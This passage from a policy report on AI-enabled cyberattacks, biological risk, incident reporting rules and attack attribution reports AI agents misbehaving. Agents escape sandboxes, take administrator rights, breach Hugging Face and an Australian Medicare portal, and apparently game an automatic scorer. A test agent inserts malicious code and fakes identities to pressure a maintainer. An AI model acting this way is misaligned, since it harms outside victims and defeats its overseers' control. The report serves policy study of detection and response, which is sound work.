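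ARTEX doesn't quite fit any of the four routes because it contains no AI model. Users connect it to a model of their choice, most often a cheap one from DeepSeek. A government that controlled only models would miss the software that makes them useful to unskilled attackers. That software is no easier to recall than model weights. The developer took ARTEX down on October 8, but copies and a paid version still circulate. *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) reports that the developer denied any responsibility for crimes committed with it.

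Both governments and criminals use ARTEX. The table sorts GTG-1002 and the ARTEX cases described in iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* by whom investigators hold responsible.

| Case | Who was responsible | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | State-backed: Chinese group, according to Anthropic | About 30 targets, a few break-ins |
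| ConnectWise customers, October 2026 | State-aligned: Storm-0940, a China-aligned group, according to Microsoft | Over 2,250 customer environments targeted, at least 162 compromised |
| Vapor Panda, 2026 | Espionage: Chinese group, according to CrowdStrike | Over 200 organizations targeted, at least 9 compromised |
| Three South Korean banks, 2026 | Apparently criminal: Chinese-speaking attacker with a financial motive | Personal data of about 67,000 people exposed |
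| South Korean gang, 2026 | Criminal: police arrested seven suspects | Over 90 organizations attacked, about 8.2 million records stolen |

The ConnectWise attackers tried to enter 2,250 customer environments, according to IBTimes UK, although the FBI's alert gives the impression that they gained access to all of them. Confirmed break-ins were about 7% of the targets in that case and less than 5% in Vapor Panda's. Investigators may have missed some, but these campaigns seem to have relied on trying a very large number of targets.

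The US cybersecurity agency CISA has a similar view of tools like ARTEX. Its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) states that they let attackers work faster and hit more organizations, but do not change attackers' techniques or the weaknesses they exploit. By November, CISA had responded to numerous such incidents at US federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure organizations, but it does not say how many of them criminals carried out. The Jakarta Post reports recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department, but it names no culprit for any of them, so they can't count as evidence about non-state groups either.

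Nobody has properly measured how much AI added to what the criminals could already do. The South Korean thefts were large, but criminals stole millions of records long before they had AI agents. The main change may be that a gang now needs fewer skilled people. Zhang and colleagues describe the same concern in China, where a government-affiliated institute tested fifteen Chinese code-writing models and rated two as high risk. The institute worried, among other things, about how often non-professionals could use such models to produce complete attack code.

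None of the criminal cases in the table is a state-level attack, meaning one that destabilizes a country's energy supply or finances. But criminals now use some of the same tools as state-backed groups, which makes the two groups harder to tell apart.

### The laboratory trial with novices

Most evidence on biology concerns AI models' knowledge. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models first matched its expert baseline on open-ended chemistry and biology questions in 2024 and have since exceeded it by up to 60%. Models are also increasingly able to help people in the laboratory in real time.

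*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested whether AI helps novices carry out experiments, which is much harder than answering questions about them. In the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks modeled on work with viruses. The researchers randomly assigned about half to use AI models, while the others had only the internet.

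The main outcome was whether a participant completed the whole workflow. Four of the 77 participants in the AI group did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). These numbers are too small to show that AI made no difference or did slight harm. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates nearly equal.

The individual tasks are more informative because more people succeeded at them. The AI group did better on four of the five, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks in a Bayesian analysis and estimated that AI made a participant about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical one. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate handicap to a large benefit. They also chose this analysis after seeing the data, which is a reason to trust it less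 than the main result.

The trial still shows that mid-2025 models are unlikely to have turned novices into competent laboratory workers, because more than nine in ten of those who had AI failed to finish. It can't rule out a smaller effect that would matter if a great many people tried.

### Developers' thresholds

In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both treated their leading models as having reached the first of each company's two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, but not the second. Broadly, a model reaches the first threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to produce a known weapon. The second concerns help with new weapons, which could be far more destructive. In its June system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but that it fell short of the second threshold.

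The trial and these judgments are compatible, most obviously because they concern different models. Participants in the trial used models from mid-2025, and AI has improved a great deal since. No published laboratory trial has tested whether 2026 models help novices more.

The trial and the developers' thresholds also differ in their standard of proof. A trial finds an effect only if it is large enough to stand out from chance, while a developer may apply a threshold because it cannot rule out the danger. Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards on that basis in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same two months later while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence. Both decisions concerned models from about the same time as those in the trial. Reaching the first threshold may therefore show only that a developer is no longer confident the model is safe.

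The thresholds also cover different people. Someone with a science degree may benefit more from an AI model than a complete novice, who doesn't know which of its suggestions to doubt. A well-resourced team already has equipment and experience, so it might need only good advice on a single difficult step.

The trial is better evidence about what it measured because it compared people with and without AI. The developers' judgments are more current, but outsiders can't fully check them. Commercial interests could bias them in either direction, because saying that a model has reached a higher threshold brings costly safeguards but also advertises the model's power.

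### Are materials, skill and intent still the bottleneck?

Skeptics argue that information was never the main obstacle to biological weapons. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, or tacit knowledge, which people mostly learn by working alongside someone experienced. Few people have both the ability and the wish to kill indiscriminately. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that later released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway, had money, laboratories and trained scientists, yet its attempts at biological attacks in the early 1990s killed nobody. The trial fits this view, since most participants failed despite having an AI model to consult.

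However, AI may weaken some of these obstacles too. Experienced colleagues are useful largely because they can suggest why an experiment failed, and AISI finds that models are getting better at this. In the Brookings collection, Kyle Chan adds that AI could help unskilled people find materials and plan how to spread a pathogen, which has otherwise been a key bottleneck. Aum Shinrikyo shows that non-state groups do occasionally have the intent, and its scientists might have done better with an AI adviser that could spot their mistakes.

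The skeptics have the stronger case on materials, which AI can help someone find but cannot supply. Screening DNA orders therefore remains useful however capable the models become. Their case is weaker on tacit knowledge, because the trial supports them for mid-2025 models but they have no comparable evidence for later ones. AI probably doesn't make many more people want to cause mass deaths, but it could let more of the people who already have that intent act on it.

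The same argument is much less reassuring for cyberattacks. An attacker needs no special materials, can practice cheaply and gets immediate feedback when something fails. Criminals also have an obvious financial motive. Attackers must still get into a network, evade its defenders and, if they use a hosted model, get past its safeguards. Mathur doubts that these obstacles will meaningfully stop an attack. That seems too pessimistic for well-defended organizations, but it may well be right for the many that are slow to fix known flaws.

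### What is measured and what is inferred

In cyber, AISI has measured how well models without safeguards attack simulated networks and how far open-weight models trail on such tests. Investigators have also documented criminals using AI in real thefts. This does not establish that those criminals needed AI. It is even weaker evidence that a non-state group could now disable a power grid or a banking system, because the simulations had no human defenders and the real cases involved stolen data.

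In biology, researchers have measured how well models answer expert questions and how well one group of novices performed with mid-2025 models. No one knows whether today's models would help novices more. People who say they would are extrapolating from models' answers to expert questions, while people who say they wouldn't are relying on the novice trial, which tested models that are now more than a year old.

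## Which events should set off a response, and who must be told?

Governments will rarely be sure what an AI agent has done or what a new model lets criminals do, so they have to decide in advance how much evidence is enough to act on. A low threshold produces more reports than anyone can read. If twelve companies each reported ten agent failures a day, they would send nearly 44,000 notices a year. With a high threshold, the warning may arrive after the damage, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only hours to gain administrator-level access.

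Response protocols work better with a lower threshold for notifying officials than for ordering a shutdown. A notice can go out on much weaker evidence because a false alarm may take up an hour of an official's time, while an unnecessary shutdown may leave a hospital without its computers.

The notice also has to reach someone who can act on it. The FBI wants to cut the time between detecting a threat and notifying its partners from days to hours, and from hours to minutes, but the recipients may still be unable to act quickly. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* gives the example of an analyst who detects an intruder using stolen credentials but doesn't know who can approve disabling the account. OpenAI had a similar problem before the Hugging Face breach, when early signs of trouble did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response.

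### What the US agencies count as an incident

On October 16, 2026, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices that contain the first US government definition of a control incident. According to National Law Review, a control incident occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers only policies, controls and measures meant to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight, including implicit ones. For example, if an agent assigned to compare prices pays a supplier, that is a control incident even if no written rule forbids it.

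The definition does not require harm or an outside victim. It covers computer break-ins, but also agents that move physical machinery or contact outsiders without permission. An earlier CISA exercise that SecurityWeek described instead covered events that threatened the AI system itself, the systems it enabled or the information stored on them.

A near miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If an agent tried a stolen password that had already been canceled, the attempt would probably qualify.

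The most disputed word in the definition is "uninstructed", which means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take the action. This excludes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page, and backdoored models, which someone has secretly built to misbehave when given a signal. The agencies treat the agent in both cases as having followed instructions, although they came from the wrong person.

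The exclusion makes sense because investigators need to find the attacker if one gave the instructions, while the developer needs to find out what is wrong with the model if nobody did. But responders usually learn whether there was an attacker only at the end of an investigation. At the start, they may know only that an agent has sent customer records to an unknown address. Establishing the cause can be slow, partly because AI systems may behave differently under similar conditions, which makes incidents hard to reproduce. Participants in a NIST workshop raised this difficulty, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

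Responders can avoid this problem by treating every such event as a control incident until they have evidence of an attacker, and correcting the label later. NIST's next guidance could make this harder. MeriTalk reports that the agency is considering one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. A response team that does not know the cause will not know which part to follow, unless both start with the same steps.

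### Whom the developer should tell

The last three of the ten practices deal with reporting. Developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including third parties it only passed through on its way to the final target, and give the victims' security teams timelines and transcripts. They should also meet their legal duties to report to CISA and law enforcement, and then voluntarily tell NIST and the NSA about control incidents and near misses.

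These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. This focus is sensible because a standard breach report would describe how an intruder got into Hugging Face but could easily omit that the intruder was trying to fool an automatic scorer. Where appropriate, developers should also inform the public "as early as feasible", according to The Vanguard USA.

These practices are all voluntary, but National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for judging whether a company acted reasonably. If so, courts and insurers might give them some force that the agencies did not.

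A co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects that the NIST document neglects victims. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* points out that the document is mainly for organizations that train or test agents, and that none of the known victims was doing so when an agent reached them. By the article's count, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases of unauthorized agent behavior between July and October, and about half affected an outside party. Mitiga sells security services to the kind of company that could be a victim, but the document does have this gap. The May 2026 guidance that CISA (2026) issued with agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK fills only part of it, because that guidance is for organizations adopting agents, and Services Australia, for example, had not adopted the agent that entered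 its Medicare portal.

The article's best point is that late notice can leave a victim without some of the evidence, even if the agent did little damage. Companies typically delete their security logs after 90 days. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare intrusion after 84 days, and Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. By then, a victim with ordinary log settings might have nothing left to investigate.

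### Warning signs and warning levels

Definitions help once something has gone wrong, but governments would prefer to detect problems earlier. In 2025, Somani and colleagues found no consensus on which AI capabilities could lead to a loss of control or on which warning signs are best. Detection depended mainly on tests before release and on developers' own monitoring, with little independent checking.

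Their study recommends that governments and developers agree on a definition and on criteria for detection. It also recommends that developers write clear escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly, and that governments consider mandatory reporting, protect whistleblowers at AI companies and give them a channel for disclosures.

The United States now has an official definition, and California and New York have since passed reporting laws. But the study's central criticism, that no clear threshold existed for starting an emergency response, still largely holds.

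In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) of the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a US think tank, offer a scale that could supply one. They borrow a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of an approaching attack. Analysts list worrying behaviors in advance and then watch for documented cases. Their seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorized acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal, and gradual drift away from safe behavior. The scale has a baseline and five warning levels.

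| Level | Main conditions |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indicators observed in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Indicators observed only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings on the same indicator |
| 3, high | A consistent pattern across several real incidents; two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4, severe | Widespread real incidents; three or more indicators in one case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
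| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that the upper levels may come too late to be much use, because by Level 4 the systems may already be in wide use and AI may act too fast for people to contain it. The scale also doesn't specify actions for each level, so a government that adopted it would still have to decide what to change when the level rises.

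### The Hugging Face breach under two schemes

OpenAI would have had very different warnings of the Hugging Face breach under the US definition and the IST scale. By May 26, agents in training and testing had, without being told to, used a shared internal service to reach the internet, which the sandboxes were meant to prevent. This was more than six weeks before the breach, and it would arguably already have counted as a control incident under the US definition, which the agencies did not publish until October. The case for calling it "significant" became stronger on June 26, when agents gained administrator rights over the service.

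On the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) scale, the same events belong at Level 1 because they all happened inside OpenAI's research systems. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) sets Level 2 at the point where incidents move from a test environment to a production one. Here, that happened on July 11 at the earliest, when agents were already taking Hugging Face's data.

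The US definition therefore gives the earlier warning, but the operator has to apply it. In June, OpenAI's staff saw agents exchanging messages through the service and let the run continue. They might just as easily have decided that the event wasn't significant. Outsiders can apply the IST scale, but only to what a company or its victim has disclosed. IST published its rating on August 6, about two weeks after OpenAI acknowledged its role.

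That rating was Level 2, and it covered the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's incidents and a case from the UK AI Security Institute's tests together. The wording of the scale could support a higher rating. One condition for Level 3 is two indicators in the same system, and IST finds two in the Hugging Face breach: unauthorized acquisition of resources and pursuit of the wrong goal. In the UK case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. IST finds three indicators in that case, which meets one condition for Level 4.

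Whether Level 4 applies depends on whether it requires one of its conditions or all of them, and the scale does not make this clear. If it requires all of them, Level 2 or 3 is reasonable, since the incidents were not widespread. This ambiguity does little harm in a think tank's commentary, but if a government had tied emergency powers to Level 4, lawyers would be disputing how to read the definition while the agents were still running.

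### What the law requires

Legal reporting duties set stricter requirements than voluntary practices do for who must do what, and by when. The table compares four sets of rules. "Critical safety incident" is California's term, and New York uses a largely similar definition.

| Event | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| **EU code of practice for general-purpose AI** | | |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
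| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | Same |
| Death of a person | 10 days | Same |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same |
| **California's SB 53** | | |
| Critical safety incident | 15 days | State Office of Emergency Services |
| Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
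| **New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027** | | |
| Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| **US cyber-incident reporting law (CIRCIA)** | | |
| Substantial cyber incident at a critical infrastructure organization | 72 hours | CISA |
| Ransom payment by such an organization | 24 hours | CISA |

The rules differ in legal force. Signing the EU code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act separately requires providers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. Congress passed CIRCIA in 2022, but companies do not have to comply until CISA's final rule takes effect. The Vanguard USA mentions a US Senate bill that would require large AI suppliers to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

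The choice of events matters more than the deadlines. California law defines four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, theft of weights and loss of control of a model, count only if someone dies or is injured. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

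The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage, so only the fourth description could apply. Even that is doubtful, because the agents seem to have targeted an automatic scorer, and it is arguable whether fooling a scorer counts as deceiving the developer. The best-documented control incident of 2026 may therefore have fallen outside a law written largely with such systems in mind. The incident fits the EU code more easily, as a serious cybersecurity breach involving the developer's model.

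None of the four clearly requires a developer to warn a foreign government. If OpenAI had reported the Medicare intrusion under the EU code, the report would have gone to EU officials, and Australia would have depended on them to pass it on. The code's deadlines also start only when a developer learns that its model was involved, so they would not have shortened the weeks it took OpenAI to find out.

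In slides for a NIST workshop in May, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, warned against deadlines too short for a thorough analysis and cautioned governments not to assume that requiring reports makes them able to respond. Both warnings are reasonable, but the first is not a strong argument for long deadlines. The EU code already separates a short initial report from the full analysis, which may follow up to 60 days after the developer has resolved the incident. The first notice needs to contain little more than what happened, which systems are affected and whom to call.

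Short mandatory deadlines work best for a small number of grave events. They work poorly for near misses, because a company that fears punishment has an incentive not to recognize them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine safety-critical industries, discusses voluntary channels and near-miss reporting alongside mandatory thresholds. AI probably needs both voluntary and mandatory channels. In its slides, the forum cautions governments against rules under which voluntarily sharing safety information accidentally triggers a formal reporting duty. Companies will share less if that happens.

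### Triggers when there has been no incident

A dangerous capability can spread without any incident that would have to be reported under a reporting law. Governments could respond to a test result, an open release, a leak of weights or a first misuse, but they would have much more time to act after some of these events than after others.

The first sign of a dangerous capability is usually a test result, which can matter before any criminal has used the model. A model's successful attack on a simulated network without human defenders is weak grounds for drastic action, but it is enough to justify telling power companies and hospitals what to expect. The Frontier Model Forum, through which developers share information, already has a category for such findings, "capabilities of concern". But the forum takes no part in mandatory reporting, and its categories do not oblige anyone to warn a government.

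An open release is lawful and public, and none of the rules in the table requires it to be reported. A trigger at release would also come too late to prevent anything. But open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months on cyber tasks, so governments can treat a worrying result from a closed model as a warning that open models may soon be able to do the same. If defenders would need a year to fix the flaws that the model exploits, officials should assume they have less time than that and start with the most important systems.

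Theft of weights is probably the clearest trigger of the four. It is a definite event, it has so far been rare, and an early warning gives other governments some chance to watch for copies. The EU code gives signatories five days to report a theft, whether or not anyone has been harmed. But California treats a theft as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, and by then the copies may have spread widely.

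A government that waits for a first misuse before responding has the strongest evidence but the least time to act. A first misuse shows that someone outside a laboratory can and will use the capability, which no test can show. Misuse can then spread quickly, and attackers around the world had taken up ARTEX by the month after its publication. A first misuse is also easy to miss, because the victim may never learn that the attacker used AI.

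The first evidence will often be several weak signals, none of which would cross a threshold by itself. In the Oman Observer article *Warning lights on AI are blinking again*, Jen Easterly, who led CISA from 2021 to 2025, proposes a council to examine such signals together. Its members would ask which dangerous but plausible explanation fits the signals and what officials should do now if it were true. Each meeting would end with a classified assessment that includes the evidence against that explanation. Because the council would rely on judgment rather than fixed rules, it would be more flexible than a formal trigger but also easier to ignore.

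### One red line or several levels

Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a research institute linked to China's Ministry of State Security, doubts that the United States and China should look for a single shared red line. He argues that AI changes too quickly for anyone to draw a clear boundary between safe and dangerous. As the Korean journalist 최 reported in *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국 '위험 공통언어 만들자 美에 제안*, Liu proposed in September that the two countries instead build a system in which the level of response rises and falls with the risk.

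This would require a common vocabulary. Liu wants the two countries to agree on how much independent action makes an AI system dangerous, which behavior counts as a security incident, and when a developer should slow or stop training. They would not need to share model parameters or adopt the same industrial policy. He also wants American companies to lead in disclosing risks, because most of their best models are closed. But publishing a model's weights does not reveal what it did during testing, so Chinese developers of open-weight models would have to disclose risks too.

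Not all of CICIR's experts reject red lines. In *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, Li Yan, who heads CICIR's institute for technology and cybersecurity, called for a mechanism to warn of risks and report incidents, and for red lines around high-risk behavior.

Liu is right that fixed lines based on capabilities soon become outdated. If governments had drawn one in January 2026 at the first model to take over a whole simulated company network, a model would have crossed it in April, and by December it would have given them almost no information. But with several levels, the same facts can fit more than one, as IST's rating showed. Two governments that distrust each other would each be tempted to pick the level that suited them, and they would have to settle the disagreement during an emergency.

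Fixed triggers work better for events that both sides can recognize, such as an agent entering a computer system in the other country or a thief taking a model's weights. Governments could agree to notify each other of these events, whatever level they assign them afterwards. Agreeing on when to slow or stop training is much harder, because it commits each government to restrain its own companies based on a shared judgment about risk.

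## How can governments act when they cannot tell who is behind an attack?

Officials may learn of an attack within an hour and still not know whom to act against. They may retaliate for an accident, or excuse a deliberate attack and invite another. Governments can lower both risks by breaking attribution into smaller questions and by starting with measures that make sense whoever is responsible.

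### Who acted, and for whom?

"Who was behind it?" combines four questions, and different people hold the evidence on each.

| Question | Useful evidence | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Which machine or model acted? | Network logs, recovered software, records of computing use | Victim, cloud provider, model developer |
| Did a person direct it? | The agent's instructions and transcripts, account records | Developer, or whoever ran the model |
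| Did that person serve a state? | Intercepted messages, payments, choice of targets | Intelligence agencies, sometimes security companies |
| Which state answers for it in law? | All of the above, plus what the state knew and did | Governments, and a court if the case ever reaches one |

After the July breach, Hugging Face could tell from its own systems that an AI agent had attacked it, but only OpenAI had the transcripts showing that nobody had told the agents to attack. With an open-weight model, there may be no developer that holds the transcripts. The only copies would then be on the attackers' computers, and the attackers could delete them.

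Investigators can learn a lot about how an attack worked and still not know who was behind it. In November 2026, Google announced what its analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from beginning to end (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). The system combined several agents, which used both leading commercial models and models on private machines. Data on one of the attackers' servers pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites as targets. Google knew much less about the attackers themselves. Its evidence about them was Russian-language comments in the code, and it named no group or government.

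An attack described as "fully automated" can still have been directed by someone. In this case, one file contained instructions on where to enter the access keys for the AI models, so somebody had set the system up and presumably wanted the results. That makes the attack a crime people committed using an agent, rather than a control incident.

The Russian comments are weak evidence of who those people were, because many people outside Russia write Russian and anyone can ask a model to translate. In IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution*, Joe Saunders, who runs a security company, expects more false flags, in which an attacker imitates someone else. He says convincing ones used to take considerable expertise, but AI can now copy another group's language and style. Most of the people in the article sell security products, though this point is hard to dispute. AI also helps investigators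 search network traffic for patterns. Google found that automated tools leave noisy traces because they give up stealth for speed, but investigators can learn much more from these traces about the software than about its owner.

Account and billing records can mislead too. In the summer of 2026, researchers at the security company Symantec put a decoy AI service online and captured the complete instructions of a criminal agent. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) reports that the agent ran on other people's AI models without paying for them, which also kept its operators anonymous. Anyone who traced the computing power would have found another victim. The instructions were more useful because they showed that people had given the agent a criminal goal and permission to take up to 100,000 actions without asking.

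The developer's records are often the best evidence, but a government may struggle to get them. On November 16 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach and related incidents. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of stonewalling its investigation. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly. OpenAI says it has dealt with the office constructively, and no court has tested the allegations. A foreign government would have far less power to demand the same records than California, where OpenAI has its headquarters.

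*When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), by two researchers at the think tank Carnegie Europe, urges the EU to develop real-time monitoring and depend less on leading American models. The need to identify attackers is another reason to do both. A European government that found an unknown agent in its networks might have to ask an American company what the agent's instructions were, even if the government was investigating possible American involvement.

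It helps to give each answer separately, along with the confidence behind it. On the second day, a government could usefully announce, "An agent using this company's model entered our network, and we do not yet know whether anyone told it to." This would also make it harder for ministers and journalists to jump from finding Russian-language comments in a file to blaming the Russian state.

### Biological attacks

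Investigators of a disease outbreak first have to establish whether it was natural, a laboratory accident or an attack. Finding the pathogen does not settle this, because most pathogens also occur in nature. *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons* (Jakob, Kloth and Mergler, 2024) lists clues that investigators use, such as unusually severe illness, cases outside the usual season or region, and patients from an age group that the disease normally spares. These clues are less helpful if the pathogen is new or already common in the area.

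The origin of an outbreak can remain uncertain for years. COVID-19 has killed more than seven million people. There is no serious allegation that it was a deliberate attack, but scientists were still debating in 2024 whether the virus had spread from animals or escaped from a laboratory. Jakob and colleagues blame this uncertainty partly on a lack of openness by the Chinese authorities.

The 2001 anthrax letters were clearly an attack, but scientific analysis could not identify the attacker. The letters made 22 people ill and killed five of them. FBI investigators spent 600,000 working hours on the case and interviewed over 10,000 witnesses. The US Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, more than eight years after the attack, having concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army research institute, had acted alone. Ivins had died in 2008 without standing trial.

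The National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011), which the FBI requested, found that the FBI's scientists had correctly and efficiently identified the strain as Ames, and that the evidence strongly supported their view that nobody had genetically engineered it. Working out which laboratory it came from was harder. The FBI collected samples of the strain from laboratories in several countries and tested them for four mutations found in the anthrax from the letters. Of 1,059 usable samples, eight had all four. The Justice Department concluded that the anthrax descended from a flask Ivins had maintained.

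The committee found the genetic results consistent with that conclusion but did not accept them as proof. Some of the mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. The FBI's instructions to laboratories had also been too vague to ensure comparable samples, and the committee could not be sure that every laboratory with the strain had submitted samples. Overall, it found that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

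The committee's chair, Alice Gast, called the evidence "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated", according to the Associated Press (2011). The FBI replied that it had also relied on traditional detective work, which is a fair answer. The committee was not asked to judge whether Ivins was guilty, and it did not dispute that he was. But governments that expect a laboratory to identify the culprit within days will probably be disappointed.

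The Justice Department had inferred from the quality of the material that the attacker must have had significant technical skill. The committee found no scientific basis for estimating the skill involved, or for saying whether the work had taken days or months. Officials therefore cannot safely assume that only a state could have carried out a sophisticated attack, and that assumption will be even less safe if AI models make unskilled people more capable.

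The other finding concerns a terrorist group that had allegedly run an anthrax program at an undisclosed site abroad. Late in its work, the committee received limited information about samples from the site. Tests had found inconsistent traces of the strain's DNA and no bacteria that would grow. The committee wanted a more thorough scientific review of this evidence, including the classified part. During a crisis, a government might have treated such a result as enough to blame the group.

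Laboratories can now read a pathogen's entire genome much faster than in 2001. This makes it easier to find the pathogen's close relatives, but not to identify who took it from storage. The committee advised officials to explain the limits of genetic analysis to the public and policymakers both before and after an attack.

A country that does not trust another's investigation can turn to the United Nations. The Secretary-General may investigate reported uses of biological weapons, and *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*, from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes this as the only international mechanism for doing so. Any member state can request an investigation, and the Security Council's permanent members cannot veto it. The mechanism has no permanent inspectorate and relies on a roster of people and laboratories that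 governments nominate. In November 2024, the roster contained 638 experts available for missions and 92 laboratories. An investigation team establishes the facts, and may trace an attack to its source if its instructions allow.

Investigators working under the UN Secretary-General's Mechanism cannot enter a country without its permission. In 1981 and 1982, they tried to investigate American claims that communist forces had used chemical and toxin weapons in Southeast Asia and Afghanistan. The accused governments refused to cooperate, and the investigators reached no firm conclusion. Independent experts later decided that the "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia probably had a natural cause. In 2013, inspectors were able to enter Syria, and they confirmed the use of chemical weapons in four of the seven cases they examined. That was the last time the mechanism was used, according to UNODA's *Past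 UNSGM Investigations*.

No Secretary-General has used the Secretary-General's Mechanism to investigate a suspected biological weapon. Jakob and colleagues still consider it ready, citing a full simulated investigation in Berlin in 2022. UNODA's *The Secretary-General's Mechanism* (2026), a newsletter for the experts on the roster, lists a November 2025 course on managing a biological crime scene. However, exercises cannot show whether a government under suspicion would let investigators into its laboratories.

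An innocent government would have good reason to ask for an investigation of itself. Armenia did so in 1992, after Azerbaijan accused it of using chemical weapons, and the UN team found no evidence that it had. The alternative is a consultation under the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, but that has worked badly. Governments have tried it twice, over Cuban accusations in 1997 and Russian ones in 2022. Neither meeting reached a definitive conclusion, which would have required the accuser and the accused to agree.

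The UN has no comparable mechanism for cyberattacks. If a government wrongly accused a neighbor of sending an AI agent into its networks, the neighbor would have to arrange its own inspection and hope the accuser believed the result.

### When does a state answer for private groups?

A state is responsible in international law for what its own agencies and armed forces do. It is responsible for a private group only if the group acted on its instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a high standard for this in 1986, when it found that financing, training and equipping the Nicaraguan contras did not make the United States responsible for their violations of the laws of war. *Cyber Operations, Artificial Intelligence and the Law of State Responsibility*, a page by the law firm KSandK, points out that a state may similarly avoid responsibility for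 AI-enabled attacks that it pays for or benefits from. When Microsoft calls the group behind the October attacks on ConnectWise customers "China-aligned", it is judging whose interests the group serves, which falls well short of showing that China instructed, directed or controlled it.

A state can still be responsible for its own failure to act. In 1949, in a case about naval mines off the Albanian coast, the same court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Lawyers call this duty "due diligence." *The Attribution of Omissions* (Schmid and Erceiş, 2023) argues that this makes attribution much more straightforward than governments seem to realize. The victim must show that the state's authorities failed to do something the law required of them, but need not show that the state controlled the hackers.

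States disagree about whether international law requires due diligence in cyberspace. France, Germany and the Netherlands accept it as a binding rule, while the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel have said that state practice does not yet support such a rule. According to Just Security, a legal forum, due diligence arguably applies to AI agents too. States should therefore try to prevent or mitigate the harm that agents on their territory do abroad, whether an agent malfunctions or a non-state group misuses it.

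A duty on states to take reasonable steps against attacks launched from their territory would let a victim demand help without first proving that the state conspired with the attackers. But many governments cannot police every server in their country, and some would use the duty to justify monitoring everyone's traffic. Supporters answer that a state that takes reasonable steps does not break the law just because an attack gets through.

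In June, an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare statistics site. No US agency told it to, so the intrusion was not an act of the United States. An Australian claim that the US had failed to exercise due diligence would also have been weak, since there is no sign that anyone in Washington knew what OpenAI's agents were doing at the time. After the disclosures of July and August, the US government could no longer say it was unaware of the problem. If it did nothing and Australia suffered the same kind of intrusion next year, the claim would be much stronger.

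International law allows a state to answer an unlawful act with countermeasures, steps that would otherwise be illegal. But if the state misjudges who was responsible, it has itself broken the law. A government can repair its own networks or disconnect its own data centers without this risk, because neither step requires it to identify the attacker.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

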